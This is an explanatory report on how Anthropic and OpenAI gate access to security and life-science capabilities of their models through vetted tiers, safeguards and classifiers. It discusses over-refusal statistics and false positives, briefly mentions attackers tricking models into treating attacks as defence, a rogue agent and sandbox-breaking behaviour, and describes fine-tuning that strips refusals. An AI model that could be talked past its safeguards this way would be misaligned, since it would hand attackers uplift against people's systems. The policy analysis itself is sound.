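# Access tiers and export controls for AI models and their fine-tuning by third parties

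## What can be controlled: answers, safeguards, fine-tuning and weights

Access controls are the technical, contractual and legal means by which developers and governments decide who outside a laboratory may use a powerful AI model, with which protections, and who may train it further. They became urgent in 2026 because of computer security. In April, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under the plan in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to eleven partner organisations and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

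Besides choosing who can use a model, a developer can control which questions it answers, whether customers may retrain it, and who holds its weights.

### Basic terms

A model is an AI system that a developer trains by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the system does well on example data. A simple example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which continues whatever text a user gives it. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run and change the model without the developer. A model is open-weight if anyone can download the file. Early examples are the smaller versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI shared in 2019.

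Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data to change what it does. In April 2026 OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 to make GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant for security specialists. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the variant refuses security work less often and can help users examine compiled software for flaws without its source code.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some are in the weights, such as training a model to refuse to steal passwords. Others are outside the weights. The main one is the classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic opened to the public in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. When they flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. At least 95%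 of sessions involved no such switch, according to early usage data reported by SecurityWeek. A harmless request that the safeguards stop is called a false positive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions that the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

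Dual-use means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gave the example of laboratories that print DNA to order, which helps medical research but could in theory help someone make a biological weapon. He added that AI is dual-use on a further level, because people can modify a system built only for good ends to serve bad ones. Fine-tuning therefore needs its own controls.

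Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means. It is large when the model lets an amateur find a flaw that only a few specialists could have found, and almost zero when the model repeats a textbook. Operational uplift is a narrower term for help in carrying out a real attack or military operation. A working tool for breaking into a particular hospital's servers would count, but an explanation of how such tools work would not.

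Drift is the gradual movement of an approved user's work beyond the purpose that the developer approved. A tester with permission to probe her employer's network might move on to a supplier's, and then to the network of a company that has never heard of her. OpenAI forbids its approved security users to do dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization", which would cover her case. (Pentagon officials used the same word in 2026 for another worry, that a model's behaviour might degrade over time.)

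### Why the answer alone does not settle the matter

Suppose a user gives a model a program's source code and asks it to find security flaws. The model returns the location of a flaw, an explanation of it, and perhaps an input that triggers it. The program's maintainer needs all of this to write a fix and check that it works. An attacker can use the same information against any machine that does not yet have the fix.

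Mythos Preview's discoveries were of this kind. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls and other critical equipment, the model found a 27-year-old error that let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, it combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the computer. Anthropic reported the flaws in both systems to the maintainers, who fixed them. A criminal with the same model could have obtained the same reports and kept them secret.

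OpenAI gave this ambiguity as the reason for its first trusted-access programme (one in which a developer relaxes safeguards for users it has vetted). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request might come from someone about to patch a program or from someone about to attack it, and its wording doesn't prove that the code belongs to the user.

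Withholding part of the answer also does little to help. Shevlane argued that no partial level of practical know-how lets a user do good but not harm. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Its developers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

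Developers therefore consider who is asking, for which organisation, and with whose permission to test the system, as well as the content of the request. Content alone is still enough to decide extreme cases, such as a request that states a malicious purpose. But much ordinary security work falls between the extremes, and a classifier given only the text lacks the information about the requester needed to judge it.

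### From a chat window to the weights

Whose computers run a model mostly determines what outsiders can do with it, how much of that use the developer can see, and whether the developer can stop it.

**Chat.** The user types requests and a model on the developer's servers answers them, with all the usual safeguards in force. The developer can scan the traffic as it arrives, intervene, and close the account. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But closing an account does not take back the answers already given, and a report of an unrepaired flaw stays useful to whoever has it.

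Developers can also restrict access more tightly than chat does. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. The customer cannot ask for an attack tool. Anthropic considers direct access to the model the riskiest case, so it could offer these products more widely than the model itself.

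**API access.** An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The customer can automate thousands of requests and build products for other people. For instance, a firm might build a mathematics tutor by putting each pupil's question into a fixed template that steers the model away from other subjects. Shevlane pointed out that the model's developer can inspect such templates and notice if the tutor is turning into a general chatbot.

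The developer knows less about end users than it does with chat. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026 that it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose when requests come through another company's platform, and that zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep requests and answers, also reduces what it can see. The developer can withdraw access as quickly as with chat, which also cuts off the customer's own customers. But a customer who has already collected enough answers can still train another model on them, and a quota on requests is only a partial defence against this.

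**Access with relaxed safeguards** lets some users get answers to requests that the model would refuse from the public, while the model still runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. An access tier is a level of permission that determines which models a user can use and which safeguards apply. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had several tiers for security work. At OpenAI, even after approval, an administrator had to enable the relaxed setting and the user had to switch it on for the request.

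Users generally have to accept closer monitoring in return for the wider permission. Under rules updated on 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires entrants to accept data retention, with an exception for some organisations' internal work. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

A customer can fine-tune a model on the developer's servers by supplying training examples. The servers produce an altered version of the model, and the customer sends requests to it without receiving the model file. This gives the customer more power than other forms of hosted access, since retraining can remove refusals the developer deliberately added. It also gives the developer the training data to examine, in addition to what the other forms provide. Shevlane foresaw fine-tuning "at arm's length", in which the developer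 would vet each proposed change.

A hosted fine-tune lasts only as long as the developer allows. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of that model. It has also been closing its self-service fine-tuning in stages since May 2026. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs, though their existing versions will keep working until the underlying models are retired.

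**The customer's own or a classified environment.** The clearest evidence comes from the lawsuits between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which has used special Claude Gov models through partner companies since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. A monitoring tool records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

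The developer's remaining influence comes before delivery, through training the model, and it can decline to supply the next one. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington treated this influence as a danger in its own right. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and found it reasonable to fear that the company might do so against the Pentagon's wishes, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals court also relied on the possibility of updates. The California court had unrebutted evidence that an update means replacing the whole model, after new testing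 by the cloud providers and the Pentagon.

Secrecy alone does not prevent a developer from monitoring how its model is used. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment on different terms: the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, and OpenAI staff with security clearances take part. OpenAI says it can check for itself whether the Pentagon respects the agreed limits and could end the contract if the Pentagon does not. If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, OpenAI keeps much of the oversight in a classified setting that Anthropic lacks.

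Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, copy it, pass it on, leave out the safety classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing. The developer sees none of this. According to Shevlane, release is final because the developer cannot take the information back and recipients can share it with people the developer would never have chosen. Researchers have tried technical locks, such as weights that work properly only with a secret key, or models that break when someone alters them. Shevlane called control over locally run software an uphill struggle.

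### Who can restrict access, and with what

The developer has the most direct means of control. It decides whether to release a model, sets the safeguards and terms of use, vets applicants and closes accounts.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers and sell access to other firms' models, so they hold the customer's account and often the data. In practice, their systems determine what a model's developer can offer. Under Anthropic's October rules, a security team using Google's Agent Platform must switch on data sharing with Anthropic before the team's relaxed safeguards take effect. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service must wait for a new storage arrangement that Anthropic has yet to make generally available.

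Governments can use export law to require a licence before certain technology reaches foreigners. They can also exert pressure as buyers. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from dealing with the company. A court in California held these measures unlawful in August. A month later a court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another statute, so in mid-November the Pentagon could still bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Such a purchasing ban does not affect public access. Hegseth had also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models without its restrictions.

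### Structured access, 2022 to 2026

The present programmes are based on structured access, an idea that Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, first set out in 2022. He compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, since users can work with the tool but never receive enough information to rebuild it. He divided the necessary controls into those on use and those on modification and reproduction, took OpenAI's approval process for GPT-3 as an early case, and mentioned possible tiers for different types of user. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) took up the idea and proposed privileged access so that academics could study industry's models. In 2026 security work became the main application. OpenAI began its pilot in February and added tiers in April, when Anthropic started Project Glasswing. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's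 kingmakers* (2026) described "selective access" as the laboratories' common strategy and a new centre of power in the industry. The two tiers in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* followed in August, and Anthropic's three in October. Shevlane had expected complaints about such power, and suggested that governments could set the rules or that an independent body could decide on access for many developers at once. Anthropic suggested an independent body for large security projects in April 2026. In October it was still deciding on applications itself, though it reviewed those for its highest tier together with the US government.

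## Access tiers for security and life-science work

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade security work by how close it comes to an attack. Programmers need no special permission to have their own code reviewed, but penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's consent to find weak points, must provide evidence of their identity, occupation and account security. At OpenAI, a higher tier relaxes the safeguards on newer models and adds models made for security work. Anthropic offers the same models in every tier but varies the work those models will do.

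### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak, OpenAI's line of security products, includes a plugin for Codex, the company's coding agent. The plugin scans code, investigates the findings and prepares patches for a person to review. For security work outside the plugin, a customer can apply for one of two tiers, Blue or Red. The names come from security jargon, in which a blue team defends a network and a red team simulates attacks on it.

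Everyone else is on Standard, which OpenAI considers enough for reviewing code, patching it and working out how someone might attack a system. Blue is for people who analyse malware, respond to break-ins, sort reported flaws by urgency and check that patches work. Red is for advanced security assessments authorised by the system's owner, and for controlled research into vulnerabilities. In late 2026 the tiers applied to OpenAI's models as follows.

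| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also holds Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
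| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue does not relax the safeguards on the newest models. If an analyst with Blue asks GPT-6.2 Astra to take apart a piece of malware, she meets the same safeguards as any member of the public, and would have to go back to GPT-6 Sol for the relaxed ones. GPT-6.2 Astra refuses less only if her organisation has approval for Red and has Red switched on for the request. The exception in the second row applies to Blue users whose organisation also holds Red, presumably because it has already passed the stricter review.

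People who work alone lose most from this arrangement. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but OpenAI offers Red only to businesses and other organisations. Some individuals may have Red as an exception, but they cannot apply for it. Independent researchers therefore have no regular way to get relaxed safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models.

Models with "Cyber" in their names, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber from April 2026, are variants for security specialists. Every organisation with Red is eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, which OpenAI gives after checking the organisation's security setup. API requests must come from approved internet addresses, which makes a stolen password or key less useful elsewhere. Developers must also name GPT-6 Cyber in each request, because switching on Red does not change which model answers. OpenAI will remove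 GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock are a generation behind, with GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber under Red.

Some safeguards apply even under Red. If one blocks a clearly defensive request, the customer can send OpenAI's support staff the exact message, the time and a redacted description of the task.

### Fable and Mythos, one model under two names

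Anthropic offers its most capable model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model. They cost the same but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.

Fable is on general sale. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, most biology research, and the writing of exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw). Weaker models answer these requests instead, Opus 4.8 for security and Opus 5 for biology. Mythos is for vetted users, and its more permissive safeguards let it do much of this work itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* invites teams to apply for verification if Fable's safeguards hinder their legitimate work.

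Because the model is the same, a difference in test scores shows how much the safeguards reduce performance for an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, reports that in the previous pair, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding skill, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The five-point gap came from tasks that the safeguards handed to a weaker model. With version 5.2, Anthropic measured a gap of only 0.7 points on a different test made of scientific tasks. The two tests are too different to prove that the safeguards reduced performance less in the newer version. But Help Net Security reported that Anthropic also counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, which also suggests a smaller effect.

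The boundary between the two products also changes. Anthropic barred Fable from finding vulnerabilities until September 2026, when it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for them, but still not to write exploits or scan compiled programs for flaws. Since then, maintainers who only want to find weaknesses in their own source code have had less reason to apply for Mythos.

### Anthropic's three security tiers

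Security workers apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Until October 2026, the program had a single tier and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, responding to break-ins, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, imitation of real attackers, development of attack tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
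| Intended users | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, independent researchers | Penetration-testing firms and companies' own red teams | Teams that test systems such as flight software, power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Plans | All paid plans | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
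| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers that person alone | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer in late 2026 because of demand | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Independent researchers with Defense Access can therefore analyse malware with Anthropic's strongest public model under relaxed safeguards. OpenAI's Blue does not allow this with GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers on Pro, the cheapest paid plan, have to buy additional usage credits to use Mythos. In August 2026, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

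Defense Access covers confirming that a flaw is real, and Red Team Access covers developing an exploit. In practice the two tasks overlap, because the surest way to confirm a flaw is to trigger it. Bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws for rewards from companies, can apply only for the lower tier, but they often have to show a working attack to be paid.

Every administrator of an organisation's account on the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for API customers, counts towards the organisation's cap on users, even if they do no security work. If the organisation exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within it. In the upper two tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team described in its application.

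Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, the highest tier. Anthropic considers Defense Access right for most power companies and banks, which mainly need to protect their systems. Applicants for Specialized Access are reviewed jointly by Anthropic and the US government, and must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic said in October that members of Project Glasswing, the restricted programme of April 2026, move into Specialized Access without a new approval for the models current that month.

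Anthropic forbids some work in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that make a service unavailable, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The owner's consent does not lift these bans. A team with Specialized Access could look for a way into a power grid's control system, but could not use Claude to damage a transformer to demonstrate the weakness. The single-tier programme already banned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic (2026) told a customer in early September that it would keep blocking ransomware development whatever the customer's status.

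Approval changes only the safeguards for computer security. A Red Team user who asks Mythos about engineering a biological virus faces the same restrictions as before approval.

### How applicants get in

Applicants to Anthropic's programme must first verify their identity. They show a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. Those applying for an organisation also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Only an owner or administrator of the account can apply, and Anthropic accepts one application per organisation. Approval does not extend to any other accounts the organisation has.

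The applicant then has to show that security is really its work. For Defense Access, a description is enough. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants proof, and how much depends on the applicant. A penetration-testing firm needs one item in its own name:

- accreditation from a testing scheme such as CREST;
- full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association;
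- the authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws;
- a recent CVE credit, which names the firm as the finder of a flaw.

A company that wants access for its own red team must prove that it has a security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its leader, give the team's rough size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It also needs some evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, conference talks or a redacted report of an earlier test. Government red teams must meet the same requirements, except that they don't have to prove they have a security programme. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check at its source, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot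 usually isn't enough.

The CVE credit looks like the weakest of these proofs. It shows that a firm once found a flaw, but not how the firm treats its clients' systems. AI models now find flaws in large numbers, so a credit will probably become weaker evidence of its holder's skill. Anthropic doesn't promise to approve every firm with a credit.

Account security matters because anyone who takes over an approved account also gets its permissions. Defense Access requires organisations to use a second login step besides the password and to replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer's software, and it works for anyone who copies it. From 15 December 2026, the second step must be one that a fake login page cannot capture, and long-lived API keys will no longer work. Red Team Access already requires this stronger login, along with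 company email accounts, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

Organisations attest to these measures themselves. Anthropic's Console tests some of the settings and keeps a workspace inactive until they meet the requirements. Software can't easily verify that a background check was done, so Anthropic appears to rely largely on the organisation's word for that.

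Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not publish lists of the evidence it accepts from each kind of applicant, so a rejected firm may find it hard to tell what was missing. OpenAI asks about the organisation, its security skills, the work it plans and the account it will use. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes protections against account takeover that users can enrol in and that also cover Codex.

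### Work for customers

At both companies, approval covers the customer's own security work but not reselling access. The details matter a great deal to security firms because most of their work is for clients.

Anthropic's default is internal use, meaning work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug bounty research counts as internal too. Everything done for a client is external, and each service or product needs its own approval. Anthropic distinguishes these cases:

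- **Managed service.** The firm's staff use Claude on a customer's systems. The customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never writes to the model or sees its raw output.
- **Constrained product.** Customers use a tool built on Claude, such as a scanner that returns patches, but cannot direct the model. Anthropic accepts these only for defensive work and only with data retention switched on.
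- **Unconstrained product.** Customers can give the model instructions, as with a chat assistant for security teams. Anthropic does not yet take applications for these.

Anthropic accepted only managed services in the first version of the October rules, so constrained products are a recent addition. A firm that serves customers without the right approval breaks the programme's terms, and Anthropic can remove it.

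OpenAI forbids approved users to resell Daybreak, pass on other people's requests or build Daybreak into a product. It refers companies that want to build tools for customers to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. Approved users may test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. On a plain reading, a consultant with Red could use it on a client's network once the client authorised the test, whereas Anthropic would require the second approval first. But OpenAI also says Daybreak is for "approved internal use only" and bars it from customer-facing workflows, so it is not entirely clear that this is allowed, and a cautious consultant would ask first.

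Companies with an Enterprise plan can also use Mythos without joining any tier, through Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, which runs on Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security, the product looks for vulnerabilities, watches for changes in the code and tracks whether anyone has fixed the findings. This may be enough for a company that only wants its code checked.

### A small testing firm applies

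A hypothetical eight-person firm in Ohio wants Red Team Access from Anthropic. Five of its employees are testers, and local companies hire them to attack their networks before criminals do. The firm has no accreditation or CVE credit.

The director first opens an account on the Claude Console and sets up billing, because the firm's Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. She registers with her company email address, which she cannot change later. She chooses business verification in Anthropic's Verification Portal, because individual verification would also limit the firm to Defense Access. She then shows her passport and enters the firm's registration details.

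Without any of the standard proofs, the firm has to take the route for smaller companies, where Anthropic sets four requirements that must all be met. The firm's business registration must be at least a year old. It must have public information about its testing services, which its website provides. At least two of its testers must hold certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a redacted contract, a redacted test report or a client's reference from the past twelve months. A company registered less than a year ago would have to wait or obtain one of the standard proofs, however skilled its staff.

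The director then attests to the security measures, which may be the hardest part for a firm this size. The testers can no longer use their own laptops, each needs a background check, and the firm has to control which outside addresses its machines can contact.

The director cannot edit the application after submitting it. Anthropic aims to respond within two weeks but warns of delays. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits and can start analysing malware. If Anthropic rejects the application, the director can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

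Approval alone does not change anything for the testers. The director creates a separate workspace, because safeguards cannot be relaxed in the default one, and adds the five testers. Including her as administrator, the firm uses six of its 75 places. She turns off API keys for the workspace and turns on Red Team Access.

The firm keeps client reports on its own file server, which runs software with a known flaw. A tester now asks Claude to write an exploit that shows whether an outsider could read the reports. Claude should help, because the firm owns the server and the tier covers exploit development. If he asked for a program to flood the server with traffic until it stopped working, Claude should refuse, because no tier allows that.

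Some prohibited work will get through, and Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block permitted work. If blocked, the tester should first check that he is in the right workspace. Anthropic told a customer in September that, under the earlier single-tier programme, customers who were still wrongly blocked could report it through a form and the safeguards team would review the case.

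The firm still can't use Claude for paid client work, so the director applies again, this time to offer a managed service. She explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and she names a security contact and the company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A tester may use Claude on a client's network only after Anthropic approves the application and the client authorises the work, and a colleague must check the report before the client receives it. The process takes about three weeks even if Anthropic meets both targets.

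### Life-science programmes

Biology has fewer public rules than security, and access came later. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its biology classifier covered far more than dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends this choice by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then narrowed the classifier and reported that, by September 2026, it fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than at launch.

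That helped students and patients more than laboratories. Fable still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said in August that researchers in biology and chemistry would have to use Opus models for the time being.

The restriction withholds a useful capability. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Anthropic reported that, across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. A scientist limited to Fable could not use the same model for this work.

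The Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted scientists access to Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research and leaves all other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August 2026. In September the company expected to open it to more scientists soon, and alongside Mythos 5.2 it invited life-science researchers to apply. Anthropic's announcements describe no tiers, user limits or list of accepted evidence like those for security work, so a laboratory can't tell from them whether its biosafety record would be enough.

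OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* described a similar scheme in mid-2026 for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do. Its models give approved users more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still block help with weapons. Institutions apply through their OpenAI account representative, so a small laboratory without a contract has no representative to apply through. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause researchers a lot of friction and calls its approach conservative.

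Neither company has published a checklist for biologists like the one Anthropic gives penetration testers, so biologists have to depend more on the companies' private judgement. The difference may exist partly because security already has public credentials, such as the CVE catalogue, that an outsider can check in minutes.

Google takes part in the security programme as a seller of Claude. Customers can use all three of Anthropic's security tiers through Google's cloud after linking up to ten projects to Anthropic's Verification Portal. On Google's Agent Platform, they must repeat the setup for each project. Anthropic sets these conditions for Claude, and they do not govern access to Google's own Gemini models.

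### Countries, owners and clients

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists in its published tier rules the countries whose applicants it will refuse, but location can still decide an application. In early October 2026 Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses or compel the organisation to give access. An honest security firm could fail on the last point if its government can demand its data or help, and it could fix this only by moving to another country.

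The same reasoning could count against a firm with a foreign parent company, since an owner can also apply pressure. Anthropic doesn't mention ownership in that list, but elsewhere it has cut off firms over their links to the Chinese Communist Party. It is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

In September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to admit others, both in the US and abroad, and was still working with it on wider eligibility in October. A foreign firm could therefore meet every published requirement for Red Team Access and still have no assurance of getting in.

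Anthropic has named excluded countries in at least one other programme, AI for Science, which gives researchers credits but does not relax any safeguards. The programme excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. For Daybreak, OpenAI mentions only "risk considerations" and does not say how much an applicant's country or owners count.

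## What counts as defensive use, and how the category has widened

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their security programmes as defensive, and both let approved customers write exploits and break into systems. The two companies use four tests to decide whether such work counts as defensive: what the user does, why the user claims to be doing it, whether the system's owner has agreed, and who benefits in the end. The same piece of work often passes some of these tests and fails others.

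### The four tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sorted security work by technique. Anthropic prohibited mass data theft and writing ransomware because they have almost no defensive application. It classed exploiting vulnerabilities and building attack tools as "high risk dual use", blocking them by default but allowing them for approved customers. A classifier can apply this test to the text of a request, but defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques.

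**Stated purpose.** The same page invited customers with a "legitimate defensive purpose" to apply. Almost anyone can pass this test by lying about their purpose. In recent break-ins, attackers had tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence, according to CNA's July 2026 news report *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*.

OpenAI requires the owner's explicit permission for work on anyone else's systems, a rule penetration testers have long worked under. It allows extensive attacks if the owner has agreed. A signed contract can prove the agreement, but the model normally receives only the request.

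In October 2026, Anthropic said that one reason it might turn an organisation down was "who the work is ultimately for", because some customers are more likely to pass on the model's abilities or put them to other uses. The list of reasons was gone from the page by early December, though Anthropic may still apply them. The company also chose members of Project Glasswing partly by who would benefit. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people.

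### One exploit, four answers

The surest way for a security engineer to check that a patch works is to attack the patched server with a working exploit and see whether the attack fails.

OpenAI used almost this case in May to show how its access levels differed. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, that lets an outsider run code on the server. A user asked for a working exploit and a file documenting it. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused, and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions and rules for spotting attacks in logs. With trusted access, the same model wrote a vulnerable test server and an exploit, and ran the exploit against the server.

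The user then asked for the exploit to run a harmless command on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on the local test server.

OpenAI describes the first task as checking a fix in an authorised environment, but neither request mentions a patch, an owner or permission. The model's answer depended on the customer's approval instead of facts about purpose and permission.

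Small changes to the case are enough to make the four tests disagree:

| Who writes the exploit and where it runs | Activity | Stated purpose | Owner's permission | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer, on her employer's test server | Offensive | Defensive | Yes | Her employer |
| A consultant, on a client's live server under contract | Offensive | Defensive | Yes | The client |
| A volunteer, on a stranger's website, to warn the owner | Offensive | Defensive | No | The website's owner |
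| A researcher, on his own laptop, before selling the exploit to a spy agency | Offensive | Defensive, if he says so | Yes | The agency |

The activity test gives the same result for all four people. The volunteer means well and the website's owner would benefit, but both companies' rules forbid the work because he has no permission. If the website ran a bug bounty whose rules covered the test, he would have permission in advance. The researcher owns the laptop, so he breaks no rule about permission, and a developer would have a reason to refuse him only under the beneficiary test.

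Permission also governs only where someone runs an exploit. The engineer needs nobody's consent to write one, and the finished file works on any server that still lacks the patch. If the file leaks, her employer's consent to run it on its own servers does not protect anyone else's.

### OpenAI's programme, February to November

A programme can widen by admitting more users, allowing more activities, offering more capable models, or letting approved users serve their own customers. OpenAI did these at different times.

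The February 2026 pilot used GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a few organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

The main change in April was in the number of users. OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to those in the highest tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, the company was moving from restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations to sign up, including security companies and large banks such as Citi and Goldman Sachs.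 OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British governments' AI testing institutes for evaluation.

In May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group that protects critical infrastructure. The release widened the permitted activities, and the model's intended uses included red teaming and penetration testing. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Ordinary trusted access still blocked password theft, techniques for hiding or staying inside a system after a break-in, and the exploitation of other people's systems.

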